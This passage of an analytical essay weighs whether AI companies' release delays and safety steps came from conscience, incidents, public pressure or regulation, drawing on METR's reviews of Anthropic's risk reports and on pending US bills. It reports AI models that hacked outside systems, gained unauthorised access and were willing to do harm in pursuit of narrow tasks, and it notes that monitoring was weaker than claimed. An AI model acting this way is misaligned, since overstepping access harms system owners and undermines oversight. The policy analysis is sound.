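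Amodei argued in October that Anthropic had made sacrifices, in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. His examples include very strict filters against biological weapons, refusing to sell to companies based in China, supporting controls on chip exports and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps involved sacrifice, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them. Some are better evidence of sincerity than others. Refusing Chinese customers loses revenue, but a company with no fear of AI might support export controls because they hold back Chinese competitors.

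### Models that companies held back

Decisions about releasing models give some evidence of whether companies act on their warnings, but a company can hold a model back for many reasons besides conscience. In five cases since 2019, conscience is hard to separate from the other motives.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published only a much smaller version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its stated reason was moral, and no law required the delay. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to postpone, and the decision brought it a great deal of publicity. The decision also bound nobody, and two recent graduates published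 their own copy of the full model in August.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI look for harm before it made the full model's parameters public, which can't be undone. OpenAI had also said it was unsure about the danger, so it is a little unfair to cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, as people sometimes do.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Anthropic no longer had to worry that its own model would advance the public state of the art by much. The delay is perhaps the clearest case of restraint from conviction, since no incident, legal duty or public campaign explains it. It looks very expensive in hindsight because ChatGPT captured the market. But almost nobody expected that in the spring of 2022, and a sacrifice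 is evidence of conviction only to the extent that the company expected to make it. The young company may also have had practical reasons to wait.

Security played a much larger part in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses first. The moral and security reasons were nearly the same, since the people at risk were the users of other companies' software. Anthropic also had legal and political reasons for caution, because a wave of attacks using its model could have led to lawsuits and a harsh government response. It may have benefited commercially too, since a restricted model needs less computing power to serve, is harder for rivals to copy and acquires a certain mystique. Amodei counts the delay among Anthropic's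 costly decisions, and it very likely did cost the company sales, but outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive.

Later in the year Anthropic held back models with less publicity. By 15 July it had an internal system, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5 model. Anthropic mentioned Model 2 only in its *Risk Report* (2026), a long technical document that covers unreleased models as well as public ones. Such a mention brings little publicity, so marketing is a poor explanation for keeping Model 2 private. Commercial advantage is a better one, because a company can use its best model to speed up its own research while keeping that model from competitors.

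The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced in November has the most specific reason, to improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Better classifiers protect the public, but they also protect Anthropic from liability and embarrassment. The pause would be better evidence of the company's motives if it continued after the classifiers satisfied lawyers and customers but not the safety team.

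### What outside assessors found

Outsiders can judge a company's safeguards more easily than its motives. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models between February and July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a security writer, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

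Anthropic justified the "low" rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its monitoring and other defences would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment that remained. If one of these claims is weak, the conclusion depends more heavily on the others.

METR examined the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out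 of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, it becomes less safe as it becomes more capable, even if its behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's reassurance about current models is therefore compatible with its leaders' fear of future ones. METR's finding gives outsiders a reason to share some of that fear, though it does not show that catastrophe is likely.

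Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it. The company removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A deeper assessment followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This time METR had seen extensive private data and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

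That reason is sensible if the evidence would help rivals build dangerous systems sooner, but a company would also give it to protect a commercial secret. The assessors learned more than they had in October, but the public now has to take more on trust.

### What has become binding

None of the actions in the table of cases bound a competitor, so it matters whether governments have turned any of the warnings into rules. The federal government began taking more interest before the summer's incidents. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Compliance was voluntary, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)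 reported that the administration had cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

On 29 September, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that promises internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

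A White House task force has since set a deadline under the accord, telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The accord still covers only American companies. Within days of signing it, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given the administration's reasoning in early September, saying that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

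States have gone further. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws apply to rivals as well as to the companies that asked for them. But they mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing, and don't slow them down.

Three serious proposals were before Congress on 4 December, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

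- The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version relies on independent evaluators and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. It also relies on independent evaluators.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research.

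The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the July petitioners wanted, because it would let one authority slow several companies at once. But it is the least advanced of the three, with only a discussion draft published. It has one Republican backer. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That delay should alarm anyone who shares Amodei's fear that AI agents could take over the internet within a year.

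Congress has a poor record of finishing work on AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### Whether conscience caused the delays

The companies slowed down soon after petitions and resignations, but also soon after their models had broken into other people's computers. The order of events suggests that conscience played a smaller part than the headlines implied. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before staff published their petition on 28 July and well before Coxon resigned in September.

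Congress had also begun work on AI legislation before Coxon's announcement. A draft of the original FRONTIER Act circulated in June, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and others introduced the bill on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On 10 September, two days after the announcement, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill the following week. The senators had very probably begun work on it before they heard of Coxon.

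Other pressures were growing at the same time. Americans were angry about data centres, electricity bills and possible job losses. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reported that AI had become a central issue in the November midterm elections. Advocacy groups that wrote to Senate leaders in mid-September cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons to act.

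Each possible cause should leave different traces:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Conscience | Restraint that begins before an incident or deadline, costs something and covers dangers that outsiders can't see |
| Incidents | Work that stops right after a failure, repairs that match it, and a restart once they are finished |
| Public pressure | Visible steps that follow news or elections and weaken when attention moves on |
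| Regulation | Similar steps at every company the rule covers, close to a legal deadline |

OpenAI's pause in August fits the pattern for incidents. The company mainly improved what had failed, which was its isolation and monitoring of models. Anthropic responded in a similar way after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents to poor operational security and to models that were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and lists changes Anthropic had made in the month since. If every frontier developer hires an auditor just before 31 December, government pressure will be the obvious explanation.

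Conscience best explains the 2022 decision about Claude, since the other causes were absent. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is harder to classify. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and its purpose was to improve alignment and security before the next model, which is what worried employees wanted. But he announced it six days after *Axios* reported those employees' doubts, in an essay that asked Congress for new laws, and by then the summer's incidents had changed people's idea of what a careless company might cause. The date Anthropic's leaders first agreed to the delay, and the reasons they recorded then, would be better evidence of their motives than the date they announced it.

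Comparing Anthropic with Meta would also help. Meta also disclosed an autonomous hack by its own model last summer, but far fewer of its staff signed the petition than Anthropic's did. If Meta changed as much as Anthropic did, staff dissent probably mattered less than the incidents. If it changed much less, conscience would look more important, although the incidents may have differed in severity and Anthropic's leaders were already more worried.

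The best evidence of what warnings achieve without an incident comes from OpenAI. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, those warnings did not lead to the changes the company made after the break-in. The 2023 pause letter also failed to stop any leading company.

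The warnings may still have mattered. Incidents may have made executives and legislators willing to act, while employees who had thought about the danger for years supplied the explanation and some of the remedies. If both were necessary, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the change each one caused. Hashim credits both the rogue AI incidents and the employees who warned of disaster for the political change. The revised FRONTIER Act may show the combined effect, since the July version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and the new one leaves stronger state laws in place. But Democrats had also won control of Congress in the meantime, which would be enough to explain much of the difference.

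A company would give better evidence of conscience by giving up a valuable model when nothing had gone wrong, no deadline was near and nobody outside knew the model existed. The public would not hear of the decision at the time, but embedded evaluators could record it with the company's stated reasons and publish the record once its secrets had lost their value.
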